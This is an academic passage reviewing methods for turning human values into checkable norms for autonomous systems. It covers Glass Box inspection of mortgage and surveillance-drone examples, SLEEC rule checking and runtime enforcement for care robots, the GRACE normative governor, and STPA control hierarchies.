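In the observation stage, someone checks whether the machine meets the requirements. They can prove it mathematically, run simulations or monitor the machine in use. In each case they look only at its inputs and outputs.

Aler Tubella and colleagues give practical reasons for checking systems only from outside. An inspector often has no access to a system's internal workings or even its design. Opening the system may be useless because the algorithm is hard to explain, or it may give away trade secrets or expose private data. Decisions by people and companies can be opaque too, and society deals with that through audits, contracts and monitoring. An outside check works equally well on a neural network and a program of hand-written rules, so an inspector can hold both to the same norm.

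A norm that works for designing a system may not work for observing its behaviour. The group adopts two conditions from earlier research on enforceable norms: a machine must be able to verify the norm with the available time and resources, and the check must be quick and use few enough resources to run at any moment. Suppose a bank wants its mortgage decisions to stay consistent. It can easily build consistency in by training a neural network on its decisions from recent years. Checking that no decision departs from similar cases by more than a certain percentage is much harder, because the inspector needs data about many customers and a definition of "similar".

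### A mortgage decision

Aler Tubella and colleagues illustrate the method with a system that decides on mortgages. They take fairness to mean that costs and benefits are divided acceptably for everyone involved. For them, this means decisions should be fair between the bank and the customer, between customers, and over time, so that the bank does not change its policy without warning.

Two norms serve fairness between bank and customer. The bank should grant a mortgage if the amount is below 70% of the property's execution value (what a forced sale would bring), since the bank could then recover its money by selling the property. It should also grant a mortgage if the monthly payments are below 30% of the customer's expected income, since the customer can then afford them.

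For example, a customer who earns $4,000 a month applies for a $130,000 loan, with payments of $1,000 a month, on a house that would fetch $200,000 in a forced sale. Both amounts are below the limits, which are $140,000 for the loan and $1,200 for the monthly payment. An inspector who sees these figures and a refusal has found a violation without knowing how the software reached its decision. If the payments were $1,400, the 30% norm would no longer require the bank to accept, but it would not forbid the loan either, because a very rich customer may have plenty left after paying more than 30%.

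As worded, however, meeting either norm's condition is enough to require the bank to grant the loan. The 70% norm would still require the bank to accept the customer who pays $1,400, because the loan is below $140,000. It would also require the bank to lend to somebody with no income, provided the house was valuable enough. People writing the interpretation therefore have to say whether fairness requires granting the loan only when both conditions are met or when either one is. In the formal version, this is a choice between "and" and "or".

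For fairness between customers, the group suggests that people in the same five-year age bracket, with monthly incomes no more than $100 apart and loans no more than $5,000 apart, should get the same decision. The group warns that such criteria can introduce bias. For example, if the bank compares expected income over ten years instead of one, it favours customers with permanent jobs. The norm also has a problem that the group does not discuss. A customer earning $3,000 must get the same decision as one earning $3,100, who must get the same decision as one earning $3,200, and so on. With enough customers in between, the bank would have to treat everybody in an age bracket alike, whatever they earned.

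A second value, privacy, can conflict with fairness. Suppose the $4,000 is the income of a couple who are expecting a child and plan to work part-time, which will cut their income to 75% of its present level. Payments of $1,000 are 25% of their income now but will be 33% later. The bank may think it fair to know this, and the couple may think it private. The group's compromise is that customers tell the bank whatever they tell the tax agency and nothing more. An inspector can check this norm by looking at which data the system receives. The group claims only that anyone can see which values the norm balances, not that it is the best norm.

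Interest rates are harder because the decision is a number instead of a yes or no. The group considers capping the rate at 1.5 times the central bank's rate, and setting it at the central bank's rate plus 2. The table compares these two rules, with the 2 taken to mean percentage points.

| Central bank rate | 1.5 times the rate | Rate plus 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 9% | 8% |
| 4% | 6% | 6% |
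| 2% | 3% | 4% |
| 0% | 0% | 2% |

A cap of 1.5 times the central bank's rate may work well at ordinary rates, but when that rate is zero, the cap is also zero, and the bank would have to lend without interest or stop lending. The counts-as rule therefore makes sense only when the central bank's rate is comfortably above zero, a condition that was left unstated. Setting the cap at 2 points above the central bank's rate avoids this problem, but the group thinks it may be too loose to guarantee much fairness. Comparing every new loan with all the bank's earlier loans would be a more literal test of fairness, but very inefficient.

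The group describes the general problem as one of granularity. A box that is too rough may rule out many decisions that respect the value, and one that is too specific may keep the system from adapting. Nobody can set the right granularity permanently, because values, norms and systems all change.

### A surveillance drone

Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum (2021), in *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment*, applied the method to an unarmed military drone that gathers intelligence with a camera. They assume the operator has no contact with the drone in flight, perhaps because communications have failed or an enemy is jamming them. People can therefore set and check conditions only before take-off and after landing.

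Verdiesen and colleagues therefore put the operators inside the Glass Box along with the machine, which was all the original version surrounded. Norms can then require somebody to check the weather, obtain approval for the flight or review the images afterwards. If nobody approved the mission, inspection reveals a violation even when the drone flew perfectly.

Three norms require the drone to stay within its area of operation, keep out of a restricted operating zone and avoid an area with an electronic warfare threat. Verdiesen's thesis translates these norms into a technical requirement that the drone can plot waypoints from satellite positions. Monitoring requires the coordinates of the three areas, which a person compares with the recorded flight path after landing.

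Each comparison gives an answer of true or false, and logic carries the answers upwards. The three route norms came from existing military practice, and the 2021 paper does not trace each of them to a value. Suppose, however, that the planners had decided that meeting all three counts as safety for this mission:

(inside the area) and (outside the restricted zone) and (clear of the threat) counts as safety

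The table applies the rule to two invented flights.

| Observation from the recorded path | Flight A | Flight B |
|---|---|---|
| The drone stayed inside the area of operation | True | True |
| It kept out of the restricted operating zone | True | True |
| It avoided the electronic warfare threat | True | False |
| Result for safety | True | False |

Flight B fails because the statements are joined by "and", so one false statement makes the combination false. A forum can also use the table to choose its first question, which here is whether the planners had the wrong coordinates for the threat or the drone left its planned route.

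The last "False" is justified only if the planners decided that a flight must meet all three conditions to be safe. A counts-as rule is an implication, so when its conditions do not hold, we cannot conclude from it alone that the value was violated. The value might have been respected in some other way, just as a mortgage above 30% of income may be affordable for a rich customer. Without the planners' decision, we can conclude only that nobody has shown Flight B to be safe. Either way, the drone broke the norm about the electronic warfare threat, and the debrief report has to record it.

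Software can flag a flight when its recorded path leaves the plan, but checking other requirements takes a person or a long calculation, which delays the next flight. For less important requirements, Verdiesen and colleagues suggest checking at random intervals or rewriting the requirement to make it easier to check.

### Modelling the procedure as a Petri net

Verdiesen and colleagues modelled this procedure as a Coloured Petri Net to show that an organisation could follow it. A Petri net is a diagram of states and events in which tokens mark the current state. An event can happen only when the states leading into it hold the required tokens, and it then moves tokens to the next states. In a coloured net, the tokens also carry data. Roughly, a positive observation adds a token and a negative one does not, so an unmet condition holds up the process. The researchers drew on conversations with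 experts at the Dutch Ministry of Defence and on an American manual for unmanned aircraft.

The pre-flight model starts with the map and the weather. If there is no map, somebody requests one, and if the weather is bad, the planners reschedule the mission. The next step requires the boundaries of the area of operation, the restricted zone and the electronic warfare threat, and it repeats until somebody supplies any that are missing. The process calculates a flight path and moves on to approval only when all the criteria are in place. If the mission is not approved, the planners must resolve the reason before continuing. After approval, they request a drone from a shared pool, fly the mission and return the drone.

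The post-flight model checks the flight against the three criteria and, in parallel, against the planned path. The results can differ. For example, a drone might leave its planned path to avoid a storm without entering a forbidden area. It might also cross a restricted zone while following its plan exactly, if the plan was wrong. Both results go into the debrief report, which planners can learn from when preparing the next mission.

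The simulation shows that the steps fit together and that a missing condition delays the process. It contains no data from real flights, so it can't show how often evaluators would miss a violation or planners would approve a bad route under pressure.

### Projection onto the three layers

Verdiesen and colleagues then placed the Glass Box method on the grid of three layers and three phases. In the interpretation stage, before deployment, people turn values from the governance layer into norms in the socio-technical layer, and these norms become requirements in the technical layer. In the observation stage, during deployment, people monitor behaviour from the governance layer and verify it in the technical layer, while the socio-technical block between them is a black box. In the review after deployment, which the original Glass Box did not have, a forum in the governance layer can hold someone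 in the socio-technical layer accountable for what happened in the technical layer. The forum's findings should feed into the interpretation stage for the next mission.

The review is an improvement, because a list of violations makes nobody accountable until a forum asks questions about it. The middle column is less convincing. Verdiesen and colleagues introduce the Glass Box as a possible way to fill the two blocks that are empty while an autonomous weapon is in use. But in their own example, nobody observes the drone in flight, and a person checks its path after it lands. The method gives the later review better evidence but leaves the two blocks empty during the flight.

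In the thesis, Verdiesen names the drone as the actor whose conduct the mission debrief should discuss, but a drone does not fit Bovens's definition of an actor. The planner who approved the route or the operator who launched the drone would suit the block better. The debrief is also an internal military meeting, so its report would still have to go to an outside forum.

### Why the drone stays a black box

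Verdiesen and colleagues give three reasons for not examining the drone's internal workings. Manufacturers often keep its software secret, so a method that needed access to it would often be unusable. The operators, commanders and others who have to act on the results may not understand a check on the drone's internal logic, but they can understand a line on a map that crosses a forbidden area. A method that ignores the internal workings also still works after a change of software or supplier.

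Verdiesen had earlier derived nearly the opposite requirements from the same value. In a 2017 values hierarchy for autonomous weapons, reproduced in her thesis, she translated accountability into norms of transparent decision-making and insight into the algorithm. The resulting requirements included a display of the weapon's decision tree and a way to download any changes the weapon had made to its algorithm by learning, so that an independent party such as a United Nations war tribunal could study them. Both hierarchies are defensible, as van de Poel's view of specification would lead us to expect. Researchers also disagree about how much an inspector can learn without internal access, but that dispute concerns operation more than translation.

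### What passing every test establishes

Verdiesen and colleagues call their implementation a toy example and describe its limits. The model leaves out some steps of real mission planning and evaluation. Experts had not yet evaluated it, and the researchers did not know whether it would work for other military systems, cars or medicine. Because they assumed no contact with the drone during the flight, nobody could notice or stop a violation as it happened. They also used existing norms from the Dutch Ministry of Defence and did not ask anyone which values the drone should serve. Verdiesen later convened an expert panel on the values at stake with autonomous weapons.

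Relying on ready-made norms mainly limits what a successful test can establish. The abstract of *Governance by Glass-Box* states that if inputs and outputs stay within the box, "we can guarantee that the system adheres to the value". The body of the paper more cautiously describes the check as an approximation of compliance with the value, and calls for norms "comprehensive enough" that meeting them will be accepted as adhering to the value. The guarantee depends on the norms being that comprehensive, which tests of inputs and outputs cannot confirm because they are derived from those same norms.

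Suppose the surveillance drone stays within its area, keeps out of the restricted zone and avoids the electronic warfare threat, but spends an hour filming the courtyards of a village. All three observations are true, but they don't show whether the drone respected the villagers' privacy, because no norm covers it. Verdiesen and colleagues list privacy near a village as future work. Adding it would require people to decide what privacy means there, who has a claim to it and which images would violate it.

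An interpretation can also be incomplete in less obvious ways. It may contain the right norm but assume a context that has changed, as happened with the interest cap when the central bank's rate fell to zero. Or the requirement may rely on an observation that is least reliable in the situations that matter most. For example, electronic warfare can disrupt satellite positioning, so a drone that strayed into the threat area might record the wrong location. Passing every test therefore means only that the system adhered to the value as these people interpreted it, in the context they assumed, provided the records were accurate.

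Two of the researchers who developed the Glass Box later tried to make the interpretation less dependent on one team's foresight. In *Let it RAIN for Social Good*, Brännström, Theodorou and Dignum (2022) object that the Glass Box needs a new interpretation for every application, which takes considerable expertise and may produce different results each time. They also think its focus on measurable requirements limits it to technical compliance. This objection applies better to the 2019 version than to the drone study, which already included people and procedures. Verdiesen and colleagues welcome the need for new norms in each new context because it makes the organisation think again about the risks, whereas Brännström and colleagues regard the repeated work as an obstacle, especially where experts are scarce.

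Their alternative, Responsible AI Norms (RAIN), is a hierarchy of norms that organisations can reuse. Each norm describes how a feature of the system threatens a value for a group of people. Analysts first extract these norms from an existing policy, such as the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI. For example, handling personal data can threaten good data governance for the end user. The analysts then check every combination of feature, value and group for threats the policy missed. Some of the resulting requirements suit automatic tests and others suit a questionnaire. A system's score in each category is its worst result there, so doing well on something minor cannot make up for a serious failure.

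For the surveillance drone, an analyst working this way would reach the combination of camera, privacy and villagers and have to ask whether it posed a problem. This guards against forgetting, but it is laborious, because 10 features, 8 values and 5 groups already make 400 combinations. It also covers only what is on the lists, so if nobody has listed the villagers as a group with a stake in the flight, no combination will include them.

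## Writing values as rules that software can check and enforce

People can check two or three norms for contradictions by reading them, but nobody can do this reliably for thirty or forty norms, each with its own exceptions and time limits. Researchers based mainly at the Universities of York and Toronto therefore think that a translation of values into norms is of little use until software can search it for contradictions. In their approach, ethicists, lawyers and engineers write social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms as rules in a small formal language. Software checks the rules, and the system's design is then checked against them. A related group in Italy also uses SLEEC rules to correct a robot's behaviour while it works.

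### From principle to rule

In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) explain the method using ALMI, a home robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook pasta and calls for help after a fall or a fire. Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped define these two uses.

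Developers begin by listing the robot's capabilities, meaning what it can perceive or do. Some are events, which happen at an instant, such as a smoke alarm or a call for help. Others are measures, which the robot can read when it needs them, such as whether the user is busy. Capabilities and norms affect each other. A camera raises privacy questions, and a duty of care requires a robot that can recognise an unwell patient to have a way to alert a carer.

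A group that should include ethicists, lawyers, developers, regulators and users then works down from principles to rules:

1. They choose the principles that matter for this robot, such as respect for human autonomy.
2. For each principle they find a proxy, which is something practical that can stand in for it. Asking for a person's assent is a proxy for autonomy, much as a counts-as rule lets a signature stand for human approval.
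3. They match the proxy to a capability, here the voice recognition that tells the robot whether the person agreed.
4. They ask what the robot should do with each capability in each situation, and write the answer as a rule.

Every rule has the same basic form:

when *trigger* then *response* within *time*, unless *exception*

An exception, which the researchers call a defeater, either cancels the response or replaces it with another. The fire service from the earlier examples could write its playground policy this way: when a playground lies ahead, turn away within five seconds, unless the missing person is a child last seen there. ALMI has these three rules, among others:

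- **Mealtime rule:** when it is mealtime, tell the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is occupied, in which case remind them later.
- **Smoke rule:** when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- **Fall rule:** when a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

### Five faults that software can find

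People from different professions write the rules, so the rules may clash or leave gaps. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines five such faults. The table explains them with examples about a robot that helps people dress, most of them adapted from the paper.

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | A rule's trigger can never occur without a violation of some rule | When a dressed user asks, the robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes, but another rule forbids it to open them for 40 minutes after any request |
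| Situational conflict | Rules clash in some possible situations but not in others | After calling for support, the robot must open the curtains within 40 minutes. Ten minutes later, another rule forbids it to open them for 30 minutes, which is all the time it has left |
| Insufficiency | The system can obey every rule and still do something people want to prevent | The robot must open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed. The exception cancels the duty but does not forbid the robot to open them anyway |
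| Excessive restriction | The system cannot obey every rule and still do something people want it to do | After a fall, the robot must call for support within 10 minutes and leave within 15 minutes of the call, so it cannot stay with the person for 30 minutes |
| Redundancy | Removing a rule would not permit anything new | The robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes, but other rules already make it do so within 20 |

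To find these faults, the software treats each possible history of the system as a trace, a list of timed events and measures. Let L(R) be the set of all traces that obey the rules R, let P be the traces that show a wanted behaviour, and let C be those that show an unwanted one. Two of the faults then become simple statements about sets:

excessive restriction: L(R) ∩ P is empty

insufficiency: L(R) ∩ C is not empty

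The software translates the rules into logic and searches the relevant set of traces. If it finds a trace that obeys every rule but still contains the unwanted behaviour, it displays the trace as an example of what could go wrong. It can also search for a trace in which a rule's trigger occurs and no rule is violated. If it proves that no such trace exists, the proof shows which clauses conflict.

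The software can find conflicts and redundancies from the rules alone. To check whether the rules are insufficient or too restrictive, it also needs people to write down the harms they fear and the purposes they want the system to serve. It cannot detect that the rules fail to address a harm nobody has written down.

### A fall during a fire

One of the two faults in ALMI's three rules is a situational conflict. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds one minute later. The smoke rule requires a call by minute three, but the fall rule forbids any call until minute four. Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict by shortening the ban to one minute. Even if the alarm sounds at the moment of the fall, the robot still has a minute to call after the ban ends.

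The repair makes the rules consistent, but it protects the user's refusal for only one minute. After that, no rule stops the robot from calling for help against the user's wishes, even when there is no fire. The same researchers also describe a control that gives the smoke alarm priority over the ban on calling. That would resolve the conflict without shortening the ban for people who fall when there is no fire. Software can confirm that a repair removes a conflict, but it cannot determine which repair gives autonomy its proper weight.

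The other fault is more serious because it stops the robot from calling for help when the person needs it most. The fall rule requires the person's assent, which an unconscious person cannot give. The tool reports this as excessive restriction, because the robot's purpose includes getting help for someone who does not respond. To repair the rule, the team has to limit the ban to people who are responsive and refuse. ALMI could not tell whether a person was responsive, so it would need a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and using perception software to check for an answer.

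As this example illustrates, the main objection to the approach is that consistent rules may still be the wrong ones, and a rule can refer only to what the system can sense. Nobody could write the correct rule for ALMI as long as it could detect assent but not responsiveness.

Calinescu and colleagues answer that the team should go back a stage and add the missing capability or remove the one causing the problem. If the technology does not exist, the money runs out or the people involved cannot agree, the team should cancel the project. They regard cancellation as a good outcome because it keeps a harmful system out of use and may reveal where regulators or engineers have more work to do. They give no example of a project that ended this way.

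The answer works for gaps that somebody has noticed, but it is weaker for unnoticed ones because nothing prompts the team to return to the previous stage. Calinescu and colleagues partly concede this. They cite Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for every conceivable circumstance, and call for criteria to decide when a set of rules is sufficient.

### A caregiver's alert and a patient's privacy

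Two rules can conflict even when both are reasonable and the system can sense everything it needs. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) studied a body sensor network, in which worn sensors send a patient's vital signs to a central hub that checks them for signs of an emergency.

In outline, one of its rules requires the system to notify a caregiver if the patient asks to stop monitoring while the assessed risk is high. Another forbids the notification if the patient asks for privacy and does not consent to the system alerting anyone. If a high-risk patient makes both requests and does not consent to an alert, the system is both required and forbidden to notify the caregiver. This is a situational conflict, because the rules are compatible whenever the risk is low or the patient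 consents.

The duty to notify serves non-maleficence, the principle of avoiding harm. The ban on notification relies on consent, a proxy for autonomy, and also serves privacy. The team could make the rules consistent by adding an exception to the duty for patients who refuse, which would put autonomy and privacy first, or an exception to the ban for patients at high risk, which would put non-maleficence first. Silva Junior and colleagues use the conflict as an illustration and do not choose between the two exceptions.

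They do describe how a related conflict was resolved. A patient changes from full to partial consent while the system is tracking their vital signs outdoors. The new consent profile requires the tracking to stop, but another rule requires it to continue. Two experts in requirements engineering and the system's engineer met to decide what to do, using the tool's diagnosis and a diagram that linked the rules to goals and values. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would compromise the system. The three agreed to keep collecting the data but to anonymise them and change how the system transmits them. They then removed the rule that restricted outdoor tracking.

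The session shows that the tool can give people a precise problem to discuss. However, no patient, doctor or lawyer took part, and the technical constraint prevailed. A patient who withdraws consent to a measurement may not think anonymising it respects their wishes, and the new rules could pass every consistency check without anyone asking patients about this.

### What the tools found in practice

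In the largest study of the method, Feng and colleagues applied their tool to nine systems, including care robots, a hospital triage system, a drone that looks for tree diseases and software that keeps drivers attentive. Working in small teams, an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules, 15 to 39 per system, and reviewed them by hand until they agreed. The tool's developers ran it only after this review, in one session with each team.

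Despite the review by hand, the tool found 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of excessive restriction and 38 cases of insufficiency. These add up to 68 problems, but the abstract gives a total of 62. The teams dismissed another 6 warnings as spurious. The tool found no vacuous conflicts, probably because the review had already removed them. The analysis took less than a minute per system.

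The situational conflicts would have been hard to spot by hand because each involved two or three rules and arose only for particular values of two or three of a system's 20 to 33 measures. But insufficiency was the most common fault and the only one that occurred in all nine systems, so 60% of the repairs added a rule. Another 23% refined a rule, and the rest deleted or merged rules. The tool therefore helped most with finding missing rules, though only where a team had already described the harm. People still had to interpret the results, and the teams debated, for example, whether it is bad that patients can disconnect their health sensors.

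The eight people who wrote the rules also co-authored the study, although Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the tool's developers. The study had no control group, and nobody knows how many faults the tool missed. The results are good evidence that software can find contradictions and gaps that careful people overlook, but not that the repaired rules protect the values well.

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of an early version of the same tool with eight people, including a doctor and two engineers. The study also yielded 233 rules, with 40 faults, so it probably draws largely on the same material and should not count as independent confirmation. Its main value is in the users' complaints. The tool did not help them find typing errors or undefined events, so they had to guess why it rejected a rule. Its conflict reports listed every measure at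 every moment, and most of these were irrelevant. For gaps, users wanted to know which existing rules were related to the problem.

Kolyakov and colleagues improved the tool and had a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor try both versions. All four understood and repaired faults faster with the new version. But each person used the two versions on different systems, and the new version also completed words automatically, so the better reports may not explain the whole gain. The list of related rules was helpful with three rules but less so with nine.

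Another tool from York produces reports that are even harder to read. It reports a conflict as a string of events and "tocks", with each tock marking a unit of time. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, had a language model turn this output into a plain description of the situation and suggest two repairs. Two small groups with experts in law, ethics and psychology then tried to repair sets of four rules in which the researchers had planted faults. Each group repaired all four rules within the 25-minute limit when it had the language model, but only two without it.

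Two groups are too few to show how large the benefit is. The study also measured how quickly people reached a consistent set of rules, but not whether they chose good repairs. This matters because a suggestion for resolving a conflict between values also suggests which value to compromise, and a group short of time may accept it without noticing that choice.

None of these studies compares SLEEC rules with another way of translating values, so they do not support Calinescu and colleagues' claim that this kind of approach is "the only way" to ensure that an agent acts as a person following the same norms would.

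### Checking a design against the rules

Calinescu and colleagues also check whether the robot's design follows the rules. Engineers draw a model of the design in a diagram language called RoboChart. Software then translates the diagram and the rules into the same mathematical notation and searches for a sequence of events that the design allows but the rules forbid.

Their example is a possible design for ALMI in which the engineers mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The software finds the following sequence:

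1. It is mealtime, the user is not busy, and the robot tells them so.
2. The robot starts to fetch ingredients, and the user falls.
3. Three minutes pass before the robot abandons the ingredients.
4. Two more minutes pass before the robot has the user's assent and calls for help.

The call comes five minutes after the fall, but the fall rule allows only four. Finishing one job before starting another is sensible for a kitchen robot, and an engineer could easily miss that it delays an emergency call. The software finds this sequence before anyone has built the robot, so the engineers can change the design cheaply.

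However, the check applies to a model in which the robot always notices the fall. If the real camera misses a person lying behind a table, the trigger never occurs, so the robot formally breaks no rule.

### Enforcing the rules while a robot works

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, use SLEEC rules after deployment too. A runtime monitor only checks what a system does. Their software also intervenes, through three components that surround the robot's own control program:

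- The monitor collects data from the robot's sensors and converts them into the conditions that appear in the rules. A room temperature of 26 °C or more, for example, becomes "the room is too warm".
- The enforcer runs the rules as an executable model and works out what the robot must now do.
- The executor turns this obligation into tasks and hands them to the robot's task manager, which carries them out in place of what it had planned.

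The rules are in a separate file, so people can change them without reprogramming the robot, even while it is running.

De Sanctis and colleagues tried this with an assistive robot for diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre. They wrote nine rules on matters such as exercise, meals and medical data, and linked each part of each rule to the principles it supports or limits. They then interviewed four academic experts and revised the rules in response. One expert proposed a rule for patients who complain of being tired. All four had published research on SLEEC methods, and the interviews did not include patients or nurses.

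For the main experiment, the researchers generated 750 test cases with random values for the conditions in the rules. A small wheeled robot ran a program that simulated what the care robot would perceive, and the enforcement software ran on a separate computer connected by Wi-Fi. In all 750 cases, the software chose the obligation that the rules required. The average delay was 76.1 milliseconds and the longest was 104 milliseconds. Evaluating the rules took 1.68 milliseconds on average, and most of the rest was communication and preparation.

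The researchers also tested 110 artificial sets of rules and found that evaluation time rose roughly with the square of the number of clauses. A set about the size of the largest in their comparison, with 39 rules, took about 15 milliseconds. That delay is not a serious obstacle for a robot that reminds people to eat, though a fast vehicle might have less time to spare.

The researchers demonstrated only one rule on a real humanoid robot, and this prototype did not implement time limits. The main experiment simulated the robot's perception, so it did not test whether a real robot would recognise that a patient is asleep, distressed or in pain.

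The perfect score means that the software executes the rules faithfully, since the expected answers came from the same rules. The exercise rule shows why this is not enough. When a patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. The rule has three exceptions:

1. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages them.
2. If it has already encouraged them, it asks how they want to proceed.
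3. If the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

The software checks each exception only if the ones before it hold. A patient who has completed every repetition but is in pain therefore gets the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they say that the robot's ordinary program should handle severe physical problems. But the enforcer could pass all 750 tests and still respond wrongly to this patient. The version of the language that Calinescu and colleagues describe applies the outermost exception that holds, so the same wording would alert the nurse. Lawyers and ethicists who read "unless" in its everyday sense may not realise that its meaning depends on the tool.

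Another difficulty is that conditions are either true or false, so a room counts as too warm at 26 °C but not at 25.9 °C. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose writing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be true to a degree, as a way to resolve ethical dilemmas. They illustrate this with a case study. Fuzzy logic would suit conditions such as warmth or distress, but people would still have to decide how the degree of truth affects what the robot does.

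### Weighing reasons instead of applying fixed rules

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection to fixed rules in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*. They argue that a fixed set must capture the full moral complexity of a setting in advance, which is hardly possible for general-purpose AI. They also reject training a single model to both pursue its goals and respect norms, because nobody can then see or challenge the moral part of a decision.

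Their alternative, GRACE, is a governor that surrounds an AI agent and works with normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of an action. For example, the fact that a patient's location is sensitive is a reason to protect it. A stronger reason can override a weaker one without deleting it, and the system stores the order of priority separately from the reasons.

GRACE has three modules. The moral module uses the reasons to work out which types of action are permissible, such as "report the risk of harm". The decision-making module contains the original agent and chooses a specific action that serves its goals within these limits. The guard blocks the action if it does not fit a permissible type. A moral advisor outside the system, who may be a person or a committee, corrects mistakes by saying what the system should have done and for what reason.

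Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary AI therapist. Initially, it has a reason to protect sensitive data and a stronger reason to follow a patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The moral module identifies only that the patient's location is sensitive, so the system keeps it private and does nothing else. The advisor objects that the harm was foreseeable and that the system should have reported it. The moral module then adds foreseeable harm as a reason to report and ranks that reason above data protection.

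Next, a patient sends the same message but asks the system not to intervene. The risk of harm is a reason to report, and the patient's wish is a reason not to. Neither reason has priority, so the moral module permits both reporting and not reporting, and the decision-making module chooses between them. If it chooses to report the risk by telephone, the guard can check that the number belongs to an emergency service.

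SLEEC rules have exceptions and people can revise them, so they differ less from GRACE than the word "fixed" suggests. But a SLEEC team that found the clash between the patient's safety and wishes would treat it as a fault to repair before deployment, whereas GRACE can operate with the clash unresolved and learn from later corrections. This makes GRACE easier to extend, but the advisor can correct a mistake only after somebody notices it, and in this example the mistake could be fatal. GRACE also leaves the hardest choice to the module that pursues the agent's goals, whose reasoning may be opaque. Like a SLEEC rule, a reason has an effect only if the system detects the fact behind it.

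Jahn and colleagues have two proof-of-concept programs, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and are developing a full version. They have not yet measured how reliably it follows norms, how much it reduces the agent's performance, or how well it learns from real human advisors.

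## Treating governance as a feedback control system

A rule that software enforces on a robot protects a value only while the rule suits the setting and someone repairs it when it stops working. Engineers who treat governance as a control problem start from the need to maintain such rules. In their view, people should express a value as a constraint (a limit on behaviour), and a hierarchy of controllers should keep enforcing it. Legislators, regulators, managers, operators and software each control the level below. Orders pass down, and reports pass up so that each controller can check whether its orders still work.

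### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The idea comes from safety engineering. Older methods explain an accident as a chain of events in which parts or people fail. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) argued that this misses accidents in which every part works as intended. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the ferries sailed, the devices worked as intended and disabled the parked cars, so nobody could drive them ashore even though no part had failed.

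Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), calls her model STAMP, for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. In this model, safety is a property of the whole system, including its institutions. An accident happens when the system's controls do not adequately enforce a constraint on how its parts behave and interact.

Her American version of the hierarchy begins with Congress, which passes laws and funds regulators. Regulators issue standards and certificates to companies, whose managers set policy and write work instructions. At the bottom, an operator supervises software that controls a physical process. Incident reports, audits and hearings carry information back up. One hierarchy covers a system's development and another covers its operation. The manufacturer must tell the operators the conditions assumed in its safety analysis, and the operators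 must report how the system performs.

Leveson takes four conditions for control from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a model of the system and a way to observe its state. A city council that oversees a search drone may want to protect privacy, have the power to ground the drone, and have some idea of how the crew flies it. If the council receives no flight reports, it does not meet the fourth condition, and its idea of how the crew flies the drone may become outdated without anyone noticing.

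Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, adds three management terms to the loop. A controller has responsibilities, its authority consists of the actions it can take, and feedback provides at least part of its accountability. For Bovens, accountability also requires a forum that can question and judge the controller, so a designer who wants this kind of accountability has to add those powers to the loop.

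### A surveillance drone, step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method built on this model. Analysts first define what they want to prevent, then draw the control structure, look for unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause them.

Suppose an unarmed drone films a road that passes a village. Leveson and Thomas begin by asking the stakeholders what they value and translating each value into a loss. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst circumstances, and inverting the hazard gives a constraint. For the drone, this produces two chains:

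- **Privacy:** The loss is that villagers lose their privacy. The hazard is that the drone records people in their homes and courtyards, so the constraint is that it must not record them there.
- **The mission:** The loss is that the commander learns nothing about the road. The hazard is that the drone does not film the road, so the constraint is that it must film it.

A constraint can also specify what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. For instance, if the drone does record a courtyard, the unit must detect and delete the images within a day.

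Next, the analyst draws the control structure. The table gives a simple one for this drone.

| Controller | Order to the level below | Report to the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Privacy law | None |
| Supervising authority | Flight permission and its conditions | Yearly review of flights |
| Commander | Mission and areas to film | Notice of any privacy breach |
| Operator | Route and camera settings | Debrief after each flight |
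| Flight software | Command to mask the camera | Position and state of the mask |

The drawing shows which orders and reports the design provides for, but people may not obey the orders, and the reports may be inaccurate.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to give it, gives it when doing so causes harm, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Leveson and Thomas state that this list is provably complete. The next table applies the list to the software's command to mask the camera (blank its image). Stating the opposite of each unsafe action gives a requirement for the software, and looking for the action's cause often gives a requirement for a person or institution.

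| Unsafe control action | Requirement for the software | Possible cause | Requirement for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask while homes are in view | Mask the camera whenever a mapped home is in view | The map omits new houses | Planners check the map against recent images before each mission |
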